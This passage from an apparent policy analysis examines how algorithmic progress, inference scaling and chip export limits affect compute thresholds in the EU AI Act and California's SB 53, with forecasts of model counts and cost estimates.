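| 2.7× | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 |
| 6× (frontier models, no distillation) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 |
| 8.6× (Scher's line for GPT-4's level) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.8 |
| 16× for one year, then 2.7× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.8 |

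The three-year figure at 16× is hard to believe. At late-2025 prices, 2.4 × 10²² FLOP costs about $5,500 in chips running at 40% of peak speed. Only three of Scher's twelve lines cover more than two years, and the most reliable of them, at GPT-4's level, gives 8.6×.

Comparisons over longer periods give lower rates still. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but the newer model scores much better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 2× to 5× a year. At those rates, matching a model trained at a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would take between 8 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later.

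A rate of 16× is credible for the first year after a capability appears. For a three-year plan, a regulator should expect that matching the capability will take between 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the top of that range is a twentieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

The four DeepSeek and Moonshot models with compute estimates all already appear to be below the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, including Kimi K2.5, which nearly matches GPT-5. The estimates are rough enough that any of the four could be above it.

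A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory notes at its start, counts compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training total, but does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data. A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs could therefore record a small total.

### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI weigh the arguments for and against compute thresholds and support using them as a first filter. Developers can calculate training compute before they start a run, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, neither of which is possible with tests of the finished model's capabilities. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and evaluation, and that the results should decide which safeguards a model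 needs.

The case for lowering the threshold is that the public cares about what a model can do. If 10²⁶ FLOP marked a worrying level of capability in 2023, leaving the threshold there allows a little more risk each year. Lowering it at the pace of algorithmic progress keeps it tied to the same capability. Heim and Koessler treat that pace as the fastest the threshold should fall, because society may also become better at handling a given capability as institutions adapt and defenders use the same models as attackers.

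Those who favour raising the threshold point to the number of models it covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1× a year and that developers use 30% to 40% of it to train models they release. They divide this training compute between large and small runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of how many models will exist above each threshold by the end of the year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

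| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

If an agency has to examine every one of these models, its workload grows each year, and so does the burden on developers well behind the leaders. A threshold set relative to the frontier avoids this. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

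The forecast intervals contained all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a fairly weak test because the assumptions came from the same years. The forecasts also include models that companies never offer in Europe or the United States, and they miss smaller models that are not on Epoch AI's list of notable systems.

The two proposals diverge quickly. If both thresholds started at 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest training run grew 4.1× a year, the frontier-relative threshold would reach about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years. The fixed-capability threshold, falling by a factor of 2.7 a year, would be down to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 1,300× lower.

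Much of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Leading companies usually reach a new capability first, so a threshold that rises with the frontier suits a regulator looking for new dangers. Such a threshold misses cheaper models that later acquire a known dangerous capability, such as helping to design a pathogen. Lowering the threshold would catch them, but it would soon cover a large number of models. By the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data already included 19 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and 54 above 10²³. For known dangers, a test of the capability itself is a better trigger than an ever lower compute threshold.

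A regulator could instead write the threshold in effective compute, which accounts for algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler object that researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to use or when to measure it. The uncertainty about rates makes this a serious problem. Suppose a law set a threshold of 10²⁶ effective FLOP, with a reference date three years ago, and a company now trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithmic progress were 2.7× a year, the model would count as 2 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold. At 16× a year, it would count as 4 × 10²⁷ and exceed the threshold 40-fold.

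Article 51 requires the Commission to raise or lower the EU threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips change how many developers cross the threshold, not how risky their models are. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which could include a model like Kimi K2.5.

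Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for companies to contest the label. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The July 2026 text still sets it at 10²⁵.

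### Thinking longer instead of training more

A training threshold works only if training largely determines what a model can do. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this link is weakening because models now gain so much from more compute at inference. His *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) warned that this could "derail" governance by training thresholds. The October 2025 revision, retitled *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that it "complicates" them.

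Ord cites an estimate that using 10 times as much compute to answer a question helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Nobody would pay for that on every task, but someone who wanted help with a few important tasks, such as making a chemical weapon, could afford it, and the law would still treat the model as harmless.

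An August 2026 analysis published by MIRI tested this on benchmark data. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed around 111,000 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The analysis estimates that a tenfold saving in training compute requires 25× more inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the token counts differ by only 14×. Over three tenfold savings, the 14× ratio compounds to about 3,000× and the 25× ratio to about 16,000×, so Ord's 10,000× is a reasonable figure if the trade can continue that far.

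Extra tokens at inference don't seem to fully make up for less training compute. Scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period the analysis examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, a test of AI agents, the smaller model gained more. A model trained with a tenth of a threshold's compute can therefore probably match models at the threshold on some tasks by using more tokens, but a model trained with a thousandth probably can't. However, the number of tokens beyond which scores stop rising has been increasing on some benchmarks, and the analysis did not test systems that produce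 many answers and pick the best.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord that long thinking does not stay expensive, because the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3× in eight months, or roughly 5× a year. Denain expects some slowdown, because a model may need a minimum size to work well as an agent. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

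This is a good reply on costs, but it makes the problem for thresholds worse. Suppose a model below the threshold can do a dangerous task only by thinking so long that the attempt costs $1,000. At Denain's rates, the same result would cost $100 to $200 a year later and $10 to $40 after two years. Falling inference costs leave the loophole Ord describes open and let more people afford to use it. A regulator should not multiply this rate by the fall in training compute, because both come partly from smaller models learning to match larger ones.

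The EU and California both count inference used during training, so it has a different effect. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is now outdated, because Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4, which alone would reach California's threshold. Counting every stage of training keeps such models covered by the rules.

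Ord suggests two ways to adapt the thresholds for models that think for a long time when deployed. One is to add a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. The other is to test capabilities directly, giving each model a generous budget for thinking. The EU could adopt capability tests under Article 51, but Ord writes that California could not do so under SB 53.

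### Limits on chip speed

Export controls restrict which chips a buyer can obtain, while training thresholds apply to models a developer has built. US rules limit each chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak speed, but not its price or the number a customer buys, so a company limited to slower chips can partly compensate by buying more.

A fixed speed limit on exported chips gets tighter relative to the frontier as chips improve. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for China, is an example. By Epoch AI's figures, the average dollar spent on AI chips worldwide in the second quarter of 2024 bought about three times as much peak computing as a dollar spent on the H20. A year later it bought six times as much, because the H20 stayed the same while other buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The right hardware rate for estimating how this gap grows is Epoch AI's 1.49× a year, or closer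 to 2× during a change of chip generation.

The limit does not necessarily keep a given capability out of reach, because the control raised the cost of a large training run without making one impossible. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s from early 2024 to late 2025, which bought the peak computing power of roughly 220,000 H100s. A tenth of that, running at 40% of peak, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 days. In practice, though, the chips were spread across many companies, and slower chips are harder to combine in one training run.

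Algorithmic progress then reduces the computing power a restricted developer needs. Progress of 2.7× a year would offset a sixfold disadvantage in about 1.8 years, and progress of 16× a year would offset it in about eight months. A restricted developer with the same budget could match a rival's current model after that delay. The rival would have improved in the meantime, so the control can preserve a lead for years even though it delays any particular capability for much less time. Officials who want to preserve a lead should compare how fast both sides' computing power grows, while those who want to block a specific capability should use a catch-up rate and expect the block to be temporary.

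TPP also leaves out much of what decides how useful a chip is. In the earlier example of a model serving one user, memory speed was the bottleneck, so a chip with a tenth of the H100's arithmetic speed and the same memory would have run the model just as fast. If a rule limits only TPP, a chipmaker can sell a compliant chip that still runs AI agents well.

Ord expects longer thinking to make chip controls less effective, because companies can spread inference over many smaller data centres, while a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place. Spreading out the computing makes it harder to monitor, but longer thinking also means that a country short of chips can run fewer copies of a model. The controls would then limit how much work a restricted country's AI can do more than which capabilities it has. The relevant rate for that limit is inference capacity per dollar, which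 by Epoch AI's figures recently grew about 1.8 times as much in a year as peak arithmetic did.
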